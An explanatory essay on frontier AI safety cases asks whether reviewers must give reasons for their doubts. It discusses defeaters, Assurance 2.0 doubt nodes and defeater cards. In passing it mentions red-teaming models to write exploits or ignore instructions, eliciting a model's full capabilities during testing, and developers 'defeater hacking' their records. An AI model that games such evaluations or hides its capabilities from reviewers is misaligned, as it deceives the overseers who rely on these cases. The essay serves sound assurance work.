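# Should reviewers of AI safety cases be required to give reasons for their doubts?

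## What a safety case is and how a reviewer can doubt one

A safety case sets out, claim by claim and with the evidence for each, why people should accept a system as safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore rigs, usually before a major decision such as whether to start operating, and someone else then reviews them. Since about 2024, AI developers and governments have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One unsettled question is whether a reviewer who finds a case unconvincing has to tell the developer why.

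Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations of 1992 required them for offshore energy installations. The older approach to assurance, especially in energy and transport, was to follow design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a company could follow the rules without ever assessing the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it does not pose unacceptable risk. A list of good practices is not enough, because the argument has to be about the outcome. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence that the method works. Critics have long complained that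 it gives false assurance, though most practitioners think well of it.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who are from safety engineering, think the AI versions leave out too much. Engineers develop a safety case alongside the system, from the start of development until decommissioning, whereas most AI proposals argue only that a finished model is fit to deploy. A reviewer who first sees the argument at that point can object to it, but has missed the decisions that shaped the model.

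### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. An objective can be a numerical limit. In their sketch, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The scope covers who will have access to the system and with what safeguards. Evidence can be test results, expert opinion or reports from outside examiners.

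The argument is a tree, with a top claim, several sub-claims below it, evidence at the bottom, and argument steps joining each level to the next. Some steps split a claim into parts. Others replace a claim that nobody can check directly, such as "the model is bad at hacking", with one that somebody can, such as "the model fails this set of hacking exercises". Each step relies on an assumption, which careful authors state as a separate claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a hypothetical example in which a developer claims it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer divides that time between monitoring, revising the safety case and an emergency shutdown. The total is seven days only if there is no delay between these stages, so the case has to include a claim that there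 will be none. An evaluator who suspects a delay can then point to that claim.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out a long argument of this sort about hacking. Cut down and reworded, it has the top claim that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks, and three sub-claims:

- A: the tests cover the relevant skills.
- B: the developer tested the model at full strength.
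- C: the model scored below the danger level.

For A, the template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. These stand in for finding and exploiting weaknesses in real systems, such as critical national infrastructure, and the developer needs experiments or expert judgement to show that results on the exercises predict results on those systems. B matters because a web browser, "scaffolding" (software that lets the model act over many steps) and further training on relevant examples can all raise a model's score dramatically, and a determined attacker would use them. C depends on where the danger level lies. Under the template, the model must not enable a technical non-expert to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.

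In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument, because its conclusion is that the model could not do the harm even without restrictions. They expected developers to start with inability arguments and to need other arguments, based on safeguards or on the model's reliable good behaviour, as models became more capable.

The top claim is true only if A, B and C are all true, so modest doubts about each produce a larger doubt about the top claim. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73 per cent sure of all three. Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for a seven-part fragment of a cyber case and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 per cent confidence in every part.

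### Who reviews, and what they attack

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Barrett and colleagues propose more layers of review. First, the team that wrote the case looks for weak points. The company then appoints challengers from among the experts on its staff who had no part in the writing. Finally, outsiders examine the case, including evaluation organisations, government agencies and independent researchers. The team revises the case after each round.

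Barrett and colleagues give a psychological reason for this. People arguing that their own product is safe tend to find what they are looking for, and Barrett and colleagues would rather counter that bias with an opposite one than ask anyone to be neutral, much as a court relies on a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe. This fits the theory, though it is only one participant's explanation.

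"Red-teaming", a term for playing the attacker, covers two jobs here. One team attacks the model, trying to get it to write a working exploit or ignore its instructions. In the inability argument that Clymer and colleagues set out, this team lists the ways users could cause harm and designs the test tasks, so its work becomes part of the developer's evidence. A second team looks for flaws in the argument. Its members read A, B and C to find where they fail, and may never use the model. Barrett and colleagues call these people "safety-case red-teamers" and want some of them to come from outside the company.

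A requirement to give reasons mostly affects reviewers who criticize the safety case's argument rather than test the model. A reviewer who has made the model misbehave can give the transcript as a reason, but one who has read two hundred pages and suspects that the section on testing is inadequate may have no evidence to show.

Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a full "risk case", which regulators would read alongside the safety case as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have examined risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, not an addition to them. This history is a reason for caution about full risk cases, but it has little bearing on shorter written objections.

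### Three kinds of defeater

In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt or objection about a particular part of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". People find defeaters during audits and maintenance as well as drafting, so a reviewer may be the first to raise one.

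The usual classification of doubts comes from philosophy. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) took two kinds from the philosopher John Pollock and a third from Henry Prakken, who works on the theory of argument. They write the reasoning in a safety case as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the letters after "unless" are defeaters. The list ends in dots because nobody ever has all the defeaters. In the old example they use, the evidence is that Harry was born in Bermuda and the claim is that he is a British citizen.

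| Kind | What it attacks | Against Harry's citizenship | Against the cyberattack case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | A novice used the model to break into a power company's network |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Harry's parents were foreigners not settled in Bermuda when he was born | The tests took each skill separately, and the skills may do more harm in combination |
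| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The scoring program marked correct answers as failures |

Only a rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. Even if Harry's parents are foreign, he may have lived in the United Kingdom long enough to acquire citizenship, and a model with a faulty score may still be harmless. In both cases the claim has lost its support but may still be true. The type of defeater also depends on which claim it is used against. If testers withheld tools from the model, that fact rebuts B, which is the opposite claim. It only undermines the top claim, because it removes a premise without showing that the conclusion is false.

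### Four degrees of doubt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer's tests contain 40 tasks, that the danger level is 20, and that the model solved 12. A reviewer who distrusts B could put the doubt in four ways:

1. "I am not convinced."
2. "I am not convinced by B."
3. "B fails because testers gave the model fewer tools than users get."
4. The reviewer reruns the tests with the users' tools, and the model solves 23 tasks.

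A reviewer who says only "I am not convinced" is expressing a bare doubt, which is a doubt without grounds. Adding "by B" identifies the part in doubt, but the doubt is still bare because the reviewer hasn't said what is wrong with B. The complaint about tools is a reasoned doubt because it identifies a part of the case and gives a reason that part may fail. The rerun also supplies evidence, and could become the core of a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

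Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat such differences as stages that a single doubt can pass through. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and challenging safety arguments, and its software lets a reviewer attach a note as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to part of the case. Someone later investigates the note and either dismisses it or develops it into a specific objection with its own argument. Even a vague note has to be attached to some part of the case, so a plain "I am not convinced" would presumably have to be attached to the top claim.

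A more detailed doubt is not necessarily a better one, since a reviewer who complains about tools may have misread the test report, and one who can only say "I am not convinced" may have noticed a real flaw. The complaint about tools could also be right and matter very little. If the model had solved 14 tasks in the rerun instead of 23, B would still be false as written, but the model would still be below the danger level. At 23, the developer's argument fails, though that doesn't prove that the model gives attackers serious help. Goemans and colleagues advise setting danger levels conservatively, so a model that scores somewhat above the level may not be truly dangerous.

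### Three questions that often get run together

When a reviewer writes only "I am not convinced by B", asking whether they should have to give reasons can mean at least three things: whether a doubt without reasons counts at all, whom the reviewer must tell the reasons, and who has to act while the doubt is open.

Whether that counts depends on what happens to B in the record. Bloomfield and colleagues would mark B as unsupported until someone settled the doubt. Under a stricter rule, B would remain accepted until the reviewer gave a reason to doubt it.

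A reviewer may have a good reason for a doubt but not want the developer to hear it. Goemans and colleagues point out that some methods of attack stay out of the public domain for national security reasons. A reviewer who knew of such a method, and knew that the tests had given the model no chance to use it, could explain this to a regulator but tell the developer only that B looks weak.

Someone then has to decide how to respond to the doubt, if at all. The developer could rerun the tests, the reviewer could look for the flaw, or the board could delay the release until one of them has finished. Whether the doubt counts does not determine the response. A company might record the doubt and release the model the same afternoon. A regulator might refuse to record it without reasons and still delay the release for a week so that the reviewer can write them down.

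## The case for requiring reasons

Gohar and colleagues make the most direct demand for reasons. They hold that every defeater must have a clear rationale, to keep the reasoning rigorous and "prevent frivolous challenges". They argue that nobody can evaluate or rebut a challenge unless the reviewer states its grounds and the assumptions behind it. Gohar and colleagues credit this view to Assurance 2.0, although that method also accepts vague notes.

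They also want a challenge to state the conditions in which it applies. Suppose a reviewer says that a drone's sensors are unreliable. If the makers fly it on a clear day and the sensors work, the reviewer can reply that the trouble comes in some other weather, and can give the same kind of reply after every test. If the reviewer had said "unreliable when the sun is near the horizon", the makers could have checked in a few evenings. Gohar and colleagues found several defeaters in the published literature that amount to "Unless it doesn't work."

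### The defeater card

Their remedy is a form called a defeater card. To design it they read 46 papers and drew out 16 criteria, numbered R1 to R16, in five groups. The groups cover how someone discovered the defeater, who took part, why it matters and where it applies, how well the response to it works, and what the two sides said to each other along the way. The demand for reasons is in the group on why and where:

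- R6: the rationale for raising the defeater, giving it priority or dismissing it.
- R7: the premises and assumptions behind it.
- R8: how severe and how likely the problem is, and what it means for safety.
- R9: the operating conditions in which it applies.
- R10: the component of the system that it affects.

R6 applies to developers as well as reviewers. A developer who dismisses a doubt must explain why, and Gohar and colleagues think this is especially important because later reviewers can then check the reasoning.

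The card has a header and six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. The example below is for the complaint that testers gave the model too few tools. It uses the same invented test as before, with 40 tasks, a danger level of 20 and a model that solved 12.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Type: evidence. Status: open. |
| What | Claim B, that the developer tested the model at full strength. Testers gave the model a command line but no web browser, and users will have both. Source: the reviewer compared the test report with the product manual. |
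| Why | With a browser the model could look up known weaknesses, so its score of 12 may be too low. This assumes that looking things up helps with these tasks. If the browser adds eight solved tasks, the model reaches the danger level. |
| Who | One outside reviewer with a background in testing company networks for weaknesses. |
| When | From the first day of release, whenever a user switches the browser on. |
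| Where | The test set-up. The doubt does not apply to customers whose version has no browser. |
| How | Rerun the 40 tasks with a browser, or release the model without one. Neither step covers other tools that users may add. |

A reviewer who could only write "I am not convinced by B" would fill in the claim and the "who" line on the card and leave most of the rest empty. If the card is complete, the developer knows which experiment would resolve the doubt and what result to worry about.

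Some of these entries are a lot to expect of a reviewer. R8 calls for a likelihood, but the reviewer can't know how many tasks the browser would add until someone reruns the test. Filling in the "how" line is mostly the developer's job. If a company made every field compulsory, it could reject a good objection because one field was blank. Gohar and colleagues don't intend this, since they say the cards should record the critical information without trying to be exhaustive. A rule requiring reasons would probably need to cover only the affected claim and the rationale.

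The evidence for the cards is thin. Two of the researchers coded the papers independently and then resolved their differences, but little has been written about how to document defeaters, so the team also drew on neighbouring fields such as AI auditing and on their own experience. They present completed cards for a drone's collision-avoidance system and a molecular program that computes with strands of DNA, and have published twelve more. Writing the cards did reveal some hidden assumptions. The drone's safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can compound each other's errors. Gohar and colleagues ran no user study, however, so nobody knows whether reviewers who fill in cards find more flaws, or whether the form deters some reviewers from filling it in.

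Gohar and colleagues also do not count frivolous challenges. Much of their concern is with developers. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company fills its record with minor doubts, answers them all and leaves out the serious ones, so that its case looks well tested. Recording the severity of each doubt would make this easier to spot. The risk of defeater hacking is a good reason to require a rationale for each doubt on the developer's own list, but it doesn't apply to an outsider who says "I am not convinced", because that doubt doesn't make the developer's case look better.

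### Critics whose job is to argue

Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts argue a risk case to the regulator. If those experts said only that they were unconvinced, the regulator would have nothing to weigh against the developer's evidence. The "dialectical method" of Barrett and colleagues, in which rounds of review set the challengers' bias against the developer's, also depends on critics giving reasons. The developer has to revise its case in response to objections, and it can hardly do that if it doesn't understand them.

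Barrett and colleagues also want developers to decide which defeaters to tackle first. Their method takes account of how far a defeater would lower confidence in the top claim, how much it would damage the logic of the argument, how likely investigation is to confirm it, and how much work it would take to resolve. If a reviewer doubts B without giving a reason, the developer can partly assess the effects, because the top claim loses its support if B fails. But the developer has almost no way to estimate the work without knowing what it involves, and could judge how likely the doubt is to be right only by the reviewer's past record.

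The use of opposed biases provides a further argument for requiring reasons. A challenger whose job is to disbelieve will doubt good cases as well as bad ones, so their doubt alone is weak evidence of a flaw, and the developer needs the stated reason to learn from it. An unexplained doubt would be stronger evidence if it came from a reviewer who was inclined to approve the system. This suggests that a company should be strictest about requiring reasons from the people it has appointed to object.

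### Fairness to the developer

A developer cannot answer a doubt, or fix the problem behind it, if the reviewer does not say what the problem is. A reviewer who writes "I am not convinced by B" might mean that the model had no browser, that it had too few attempts at each task, that nobody trained it further on similar tasks, or that the testers used an earlier version of the model. Each problem requires different work, and further training could cost far more than switching on a browser. If the developer guesses wrong, the reviewer can repeat the same sentence, and the developer has to guess again. This is unfair even when the reviewer is right, because the developer cannot find out what would satisfy the reviewer.

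An unexplained refusal may also hide that the reviewer works for a rival, dislikes the company or has misread a table. The card that Gohar and colleagues propose has fields for how contributors found the defeater and what expertise they have, which help readers judge how far to trust it. To protect privacy, the card would record only contributors' professional backgrounds, not their names.

Giving reasons makes mistakes easier to spot. In one of their own cards, on a drone, Gohar and colleagues write that evasive manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late in two of eight test flights, and that this broke a rule that the drone must act within two seconds of detecting something. As written, this doesn't follow, since 1.5 is less than two. Perhaps they meant 1.5 seconds on top of the usual reaction time. The drone's makers could raise the point at once, but if the card had read only "I doubt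 the collision-avoidance system", nobody could have noticed a mistake.

Requiring reasons is less effective at exposing bias. A rival with technical skill could produce fifty plausible objections, each with its rationale and scope, and keep the developer busy for months. Requiring reviewers to declare their interests would address this better. Requiring reasons may also fail to expose a reviewer who distrusts the company and then looks for a presentable objection, because the objection may be sound.

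How much weight fairness deserves also depends on what effect the doubt has. The developer has a strong complaint if one unexplained doubt can stop a release, but a much weaker one if the doubt only goes into a file for the board to read. The people the system might harm also deserve fairness, and they would have reason to object if a company ignored a correct doubt because the reviewer expressed it badly.

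### Innocent until challenged

The philosopher Michael Williams's "default and challenge" account of justification explains when a doubt deserves an answer. In a 2001 passage quoted in Cìntora's *Brief commentary on Michael Williams' Criticism of Agrippan Scepticism* (2011), he compares beliefs to people accused of crimes. Some legal systems presume guilt, while others presume innocence and leave the accuser to make the case. Williams would presume beliefs innocent, so a person is entitled to a belief unless someone produces an appropriate defeater, which has to point to a reasonable and relevant way the person could be wrong.

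Williams wants to block an old sceptical argument. If a sceptic may ask "how do you know?" about any claim, and then about each answer, the person answering must keep giving reasons for ever, argue in a circle or stop at something they can't support. Williams attributes this problem to an arrangement in which the claimant must always give evidence and the challenger has a "standing licence" to ask for it.

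A reviewer could do the same to a safety case. The developer says it tested the model with every tool that users get, and the reviewer doubts it. The developer produces the logs, and the reviewer doubts those too. The developer could never finish, however safe its model, and the reviewer would never have said anything that could turn out to be false. Anyone who thinks that doubts given without reasons should count has to explain what would end the exchange.

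Williams (2004) doesn't require much of a reason for doubt, though. *Knowledge, Reflection and Sceptical Hypotheses* describes a traveller with an appointment he must not miss. A friend has looked up the last suitable train, but in last year's timetable. The old date is a red flag. The traveller also knows that railways revise their timetables, and being late would have serious consequences for him, so his doubt is worth taking seriously. In another version, the timetable is current, and it merely occurs to him that track repairs sometimes delay trains. There is no red flag, but Williams thinks that such general knowledge can be enough when the stakes are high. He rules out doubts based on mere logical possibility, such as the thought that the traveller is a brain in a vat.

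Frontier safety cases concern very high stakes, so on this account a reviewer of B need not find a particular fault in the test report. It would be enough to say that testers often fail to bring out a model's full capabilities and that the developer hasn't shown that these testers succeeded. A reviewer could raise this challenge against almost any inability argument, and it would be fair each time until the developer answered it.

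The larger difficulty is the presumption of innocence itself, because reviewers of a safety case start from the opposite presumption. B therefore has no default standing for them to take away. Burdens of proof vary with the subject. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, by Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, lists the claim that a building site is safe to visit alongside the presumption of innocence. Few people would treat those two alike. A visitor who doubts that the site is safe can stay outside without explaining why, and a foreman who wants them to come in has to persuade them.

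Cìntora rejects Williams's account altogether. He objects that a community could protect any belief by ruling that every challenge to it is unreasonable or irrelevant, and he gives the example of creationists who discount objections to their account of the origin of life. A company that decided which challenges to its own safety case were "appropriate" could protect the case in much the same way.

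The other objection uses an example from another philosopher's work. You are in a drug trial in which half the participants have taken a pill that inverts their colour vision and half have taken a placebo, and you don't know which you took. A wall looks red to you. You have no more reason to think your eyes are wrong than right, yet you shouldn't conclude that the wall is red. Cìntora asks why a complete lack of evidence about your eyes shouldn't have the same effect as evenly balanced evidence. This standard may be too strict for everyday life, since hardly anyone has checked their own eyesight, but it suits a safety case well. If the developer has no evidence about how hard its testers tried, B is unsupported, even if no reviewer has noticed the gap.

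### What a critic owes

*The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011), a paper in argumentation theory, works out in more detail what a critic owes the other side. In its example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism, because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks, "Are you sure?" Bruce asks why she doubts it. He still has to defend his claim, but van Laar and Krabbe don't think his question dodges that duty, since Wilma's answer could help him see what he has to show.

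They call a criticism more "directive" the more help of this kind it gives. "Are you sure?" gives almost none, while "What about the possibility that arsenic is doing the work of phosphorus?" gives a good deal. Wilma can ask the second question without committing herself to the view that arsenic is doing so. So a reviewer can give a reason without having to prove it. The reviewer of B can say that the missing browser may have lowered the score, and leave the developer to show that it didn't.

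Whether Wilma has to answer Bruce depends on the standing of the claim she doubts. Van Laar and Krabbe distinguish claims that the critic is free to doubt from presumptions, which both sides have accepted as a starting point, either by agreement or by taking part in an activity that relies on them. A biologist who joins a discussion among biologists, for instance, normally accepts that life requires phosphorus. Their rules, applied to B, come out like this:

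| The developer says | B is open to doubt | B is a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| "Why do you doubt B?" | Allowed, but the reviewer need not answer | Allowed, and the reviewer must answer |
| "Prove that B is false." | Allowed only if the reviewer has said that B is false | Allowed only if the reviewer has said that B is false |
| "What entitles you to question B?" | Not allowed | Allowed, and the reviewer must answer |

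*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) defends the principle that everyone in a reasoned discussion should generally give reasons for their claims. The entries in the middle row fit this principle. It applies to a reviewer who says "B is false", but it doesn't obviously apply to one who says "I am not convinced", since that makes no claim about the model.

So for an ordinary claim in a safety case, van Laar and Krabbe stop short of the rule that Gohar and colleagues want. By their account, a reviewer who won't explain a doubt about B has broken no rule. They do think it is better to explain, because this helps settle the disagreement, and that critics have a kind of responsibility to disclose their considerations as far as they are aware of them. In *Criticism in Need of Clarification*, van Laar (2014) again says that it helps when critics explain what lies behind a mere doubt,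 and that in some situations they should be obliged to. But Macagno points out that someone who asks a critic for grounds may be doing so instead of defending their own view.

Marcelo Dascal, who commented on van Laar and Krabbe at the same conference, objected that a duty to help the other side makes no sense in a debate that each side is trying to win. An opponent who explains how to overcome an objection is working against their own goal. This is a problem for anyone who wants both adversarial review and reasoned doubts, because a challenger whom the company has encouraged to want the case to fail may prefer to keep the developer guessing. But it also supports a formal requirement, because if wanting to win gives challengers no motive to explain their doubts, the company has to make explaining them part of the job.

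Some parts of a safety case do count as presumptions. Suppose the developer and the reviewer agree before testing that solving 20 of 40 tasks is the danger level. The model then solves 12, and the reviewer says that 20 now seems too high. The developer designed its work around the agreed number, and under van Laar and Krabbe's rules it can demand both an explanation of the doubt and a justification for reopening the question. The same applies to a claim the critic has already conceded after an argument from agreed premises. A reviewer who accepted such a claim in the first round and doubts it in the third must give a reason. Williams's presumption of innocence fits these claims better than it fits a new safety case, because the developer has already done something to earn it.

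This argument supports a fairly narrow duty to explain. It covers a reviewer who goes back on something they agreed to, but not one who reads B for the first time and is unconvinced. An outsider who joins in the last round, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, has agreed only to the terms of the review. If a company wants reasons from that person, it will have to write the requirement into those terms and justify it by the practical benefits of giving reasons.

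## The case for letting a doubt stand without reasons

Practical benefits can justify asking for reasons, but they don't settle what should happen to a doubt given without them. One argument for letting it stand is that the developer claims the model is safe and has to establish that, so a reviewer's doubt counts until someone answers it, even if the reviewer can't explain it.

The standard in Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020) fits this view. Because nobody can know everything about a system, Rushby settles for well-justified belief. He thinks a belief in safety is justified only when people are sure they have attended to all doubts and objections. Under that standard, a doubt matters before anyone knows whether it is right. If an experienced tester is uneasy about a claim and can't yet say why, the developer still has a doubt to attend to, even if the claim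 turns out to be true.

Bloomfield and colleagues let evaluators raise a doubt to get a fuller explanation, or to check that they have understood part of a case. These evaluators may have no reason for the doubt except their own confusion, and a rule requiring reasons might keep them quiet. The developer is also usually better able to find a fault, since it has the model, the logs and the testers, while the reviewer may have only the document.

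### Doubt nodes

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, contains the most precise version of this view. Its software draws the safety case as a diagram of claims, evidence and the steps between them. A reviewer who doubts part of the case writes a note, however vague, in a red oval pointing to that part, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a doubt node. In their terms, a doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. Whoever investigates it attaches a "subcase", a smaller argument with its own claims and evidence, which supports or refutes the doubt.

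The oval can point to any part of the diagram, and the claim it affects depends on where it points. If it points to B, it affects B. If it points to the test logs, it affects the claim that rests directly on those logs. If it points to the step that joins A, B and C to the top claim, it affects the top claim.

Until someone objects, the software treats every step the developer has filled in as sound. A claim with nothing beneath it starts out unsupported. The software checks only that the evidence is there, and leaves people to judge whether it is any good. This is close to Williams's presumption of innocence, except that the accuser needs much less to overcome it and can simply say, "I do not believe this narrative justification."

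The designers preferred defeaters to a box that reviewers tick beside each step they accept, because a defeater and its subcase give people somewhere to record why a step is unsound. So they want reasons recorded, but they don't require a reviewer to give any when first raising a doubt.

### What one doubt does to the case

Every claim in the diagram is true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on other claims is true if all of them are true, and unsupported otherwise. Suppose the developer of the hacking case has finished its argument and nobody has objected. Then A, B and C are true, and so is a side claim that the three together are enough. The top claim, that the model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks, is therefore true.

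Now a reviewer attaches "I think there is something wrong here" to B. The software changes B from true to unsupported, however much evidence lies beneath it. The top claim needs B, so it becomes unsupported as well. A and C keep their values. What happens next depends on the investigation:

| The doubt about B | B | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has investigated it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
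| Investigation refutes it | True | True |
| Investigation sustains it, and the defeater is exploratory | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Investigation sustains it, and the defeater is exact | False | Unsupported |
| Investigation settles nothing | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The developer accepts it as a residual doubt | True | True |

An exploratory defeater calls a claim into question without necessarily contradicting it. Suppose the vague note about B leads someone to discover that a third of the test logs are missing. The reviewer was right that something was wrong, but the developer may still have tested the model at full strength, so B is only unsupported. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim, in this case "the developer did not test the model at full strength". If investigators establish that, perhaps by showing that the model had no web browser during testing, B is false.

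Whether a defeater is exact or exploratory depends on what it claims, not on how well the reviewer explains it. An exact defeater states the opposite of a claim, so "Something is wrong here" can only be exploratory. A reviewer who writes "B is false" about claim B could mark the defeater as exact without giving a reason. But Bloomfield and colleagues intend exact defeaters mainly for arguments in which developers prove a claim by refuting its opposite. The software ignores any existing argument for a claim while an exact defeater points to it, so a reviewer who only wants to question B should use an exploratory defeater.

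Even when B is false, the top claim is only unsupported, because losing a premise doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Assuming that it does is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The top claim can become false only if someone challenges it directly, for instance with an exact defeater backed by proof that a novice used the model to break into a power company. Evidence can also falsify the particular claim it was meant to support. For example, the rerun in which the model solved 23 tasks would make C false, but the top claim would again be only unsupported.

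The middle value lets a bare doubt count without being treated as a finding of danger. Bloomfield and colleagues say that in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used alternative way of drawing safety cases, a claim is either true or refuted, and experts judge informally how a challenge affects the rest of the argument. In such a system, an unexplained doubt would have either too little effect or too much.

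"Unsupported" is still easy to misread. It can mean that someone has found a real flaw in a claim or that nobody has checked it yet, and a board member who looks only at the top of the diagram can't tell which. They have to look at the defeater itself. If investigators have sustained it, the developer has to change the argument, and possibly the model, but if they are still investigating, they need to finish. The meaning of "unsupported" also depends on how the top claim is worded. It leaves the question open if the claim is that the model is safe, but it amounts to "false" if the claim is that the argument establishes that the model is safe, because the argument hasn't established it.

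Under the rules Bloomfield and colleagues wrote, when investigators refute a doubt about B, the software should treat B as though nobody had doubted it and keep the exchange as a comment for later readers. In 2024, their software could not yet carry out the parts of these rules that involve refutation. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether, after a refutation, people should be more confident in B than they were before the doubt.

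### Accepting a doubt

A doubt can remain in a finished case if the developer accepts it as a residual doubt. The software then treats the doubt as false in its calculation, so B and the top claim return to true. The developer has to write a justification showing that the risk is tolerable, given how likely it is and how much harm it could do.

Barrett and colleagues summarise the three groups of residual doubts in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022): doubts about gaps in the logic, about the quality of the evidence, and about steps that are valid in general but unsound where the developer has used them. They suggest adding doubts about circumstances outside the developer's control that still affect safety. These could matter a good deal for a model that strangers will use in ways nobody has planned.

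Acceptance is hard to apply to a bare doubt. Someone has to know roughly what a risk is before calling it small, and "something is wrong here" could refer to a misprint or a worthless test. The cautious course would be to ask how much harm would follow if B failed completely. But the whole case depends on B and two other claims, so few people would call that harm tolerable.

### Who investigates

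A doubt may start out vague, but someone must eventually dismiss it or sharpen it into a specific claim. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The argument is that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A doubter attaches a defeater to object that these three claims are not enough, and the objection is later sharpened: each part may work now but soon fail. The investigators can dismiss this doubt for the bulb, which is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the claim that the light works stays unsupported. They conclude that the case should have dealt with future failure from the start. In practice, Bloomfield and colleagues say, people would accept the point as soon as they recognised it and revise the case without building the whole subcase.

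They write that "we" must return to investigate, without saying who that is or how soon it has to happen. This hardly matters among people developing a system together, because the person who raised the doubt is a colleague, but it matters much more when the doubt comes from an outside reviewer. If the reviewer has to sharpen the doubt, the scheme still requires reasons, only later. If the developer has to do it, the people who most want the doubt to go away will be the ones investigating whether it is right.

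A developer that wants to investigate a doubt honestly can make some progress without the reviewer's help. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes how to search a step in an argument for flaws. For a step from some claims to another, the searcher imagines a situation in which the conclusion is false and checks that at least one of the supporting claims rules it out. For a step from evidence to a claim, the searcher imagines a product that violates the claim but still passes the checks. Rushby applies this to tests offered as evidence that a program meets its specification. The tests may have exercised too little of the code, the method for judging outputs may have been poor, or the program may fail only in runs much longer than those tested.

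The same search would work on B. The developer would imagine a model that solves 23 tasks for users but only 12 for testers, and ask how that could happen without showing up in the test report. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist that could help, covering faulty reasoning, the uncertain future, incomplete analysis and cognitive biases. In one entry, the developer notices that "uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down. In another, the developer discovers that similar tests have failed to bring out a model's full ability. A reviewer could easily sense either problem without being able to name it.

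Like Barrett and colleagues, Rushby would not rely on developers alone to challenge their own case, and he thinks motivated outsiders make effective critics. If the reviewer and the developer disagree, the structure lets both argue their side. The reviewer could build a subcase to support the doubt, and the developer could attach a defeater of its own to one of the subcase's claims. Or the developer could build a subcase to refute the doubt, and the reviewer could challenge part of it.

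Bloomfield and colleagues warn against a cascade in which one side asserts B, the other denies it, and the first denies the denial, because after two rounds nobody has learned anything. A new defeater should usually dispute a particular claim in the other side's subcase. So if the developer answers the doubt about B with logs showing that the model had every tool, the reviewer can't simply doubt B again, and has to say which part of the answer they doubt. This partly answers the sceptic who doubts every reply, but the new doubt can be vague too, and every answer gives the reviewer more claims to doubt. A determined sceptic could go on for a long time before somebody decided that the latest doubt was unwarranted.

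It is also unclear how far Bloomfield and colleagues would extend the scheme to outside reviewers. They designed it chiefly for people still building or exploring a case, and they expect developers to have refuted or accepted every doubt before evaluators receive the finished version. They report disagreement over whether defeaters should play any part in the final evaluation. Their colleague Shankar holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". They reply that evaluators may have their own doubts and will want to see whether the developers considered them. Barrett and colleagues, whose approach includes rounds of outside review, have fewer reservations.

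### Does Assurance 2.0 reject unexplained doubts?

Gohar and colleagues cite Assurance 2.0 to support their demand for reasons. They say that under Assurance 2.0, a challenge without a stated rationale is "simply unverifiable", but neither of the two works they cite supports this claim.

In their report, Bloomfield and colleagues describe vague wording as appropriate for a doubt that nobody has explored yet, and they allow such a doubt to change the status of the safety case's top claim. If a doubt has no rationale, nobody has evaluated it yet, but that doesn't mean it can't be evaluated.

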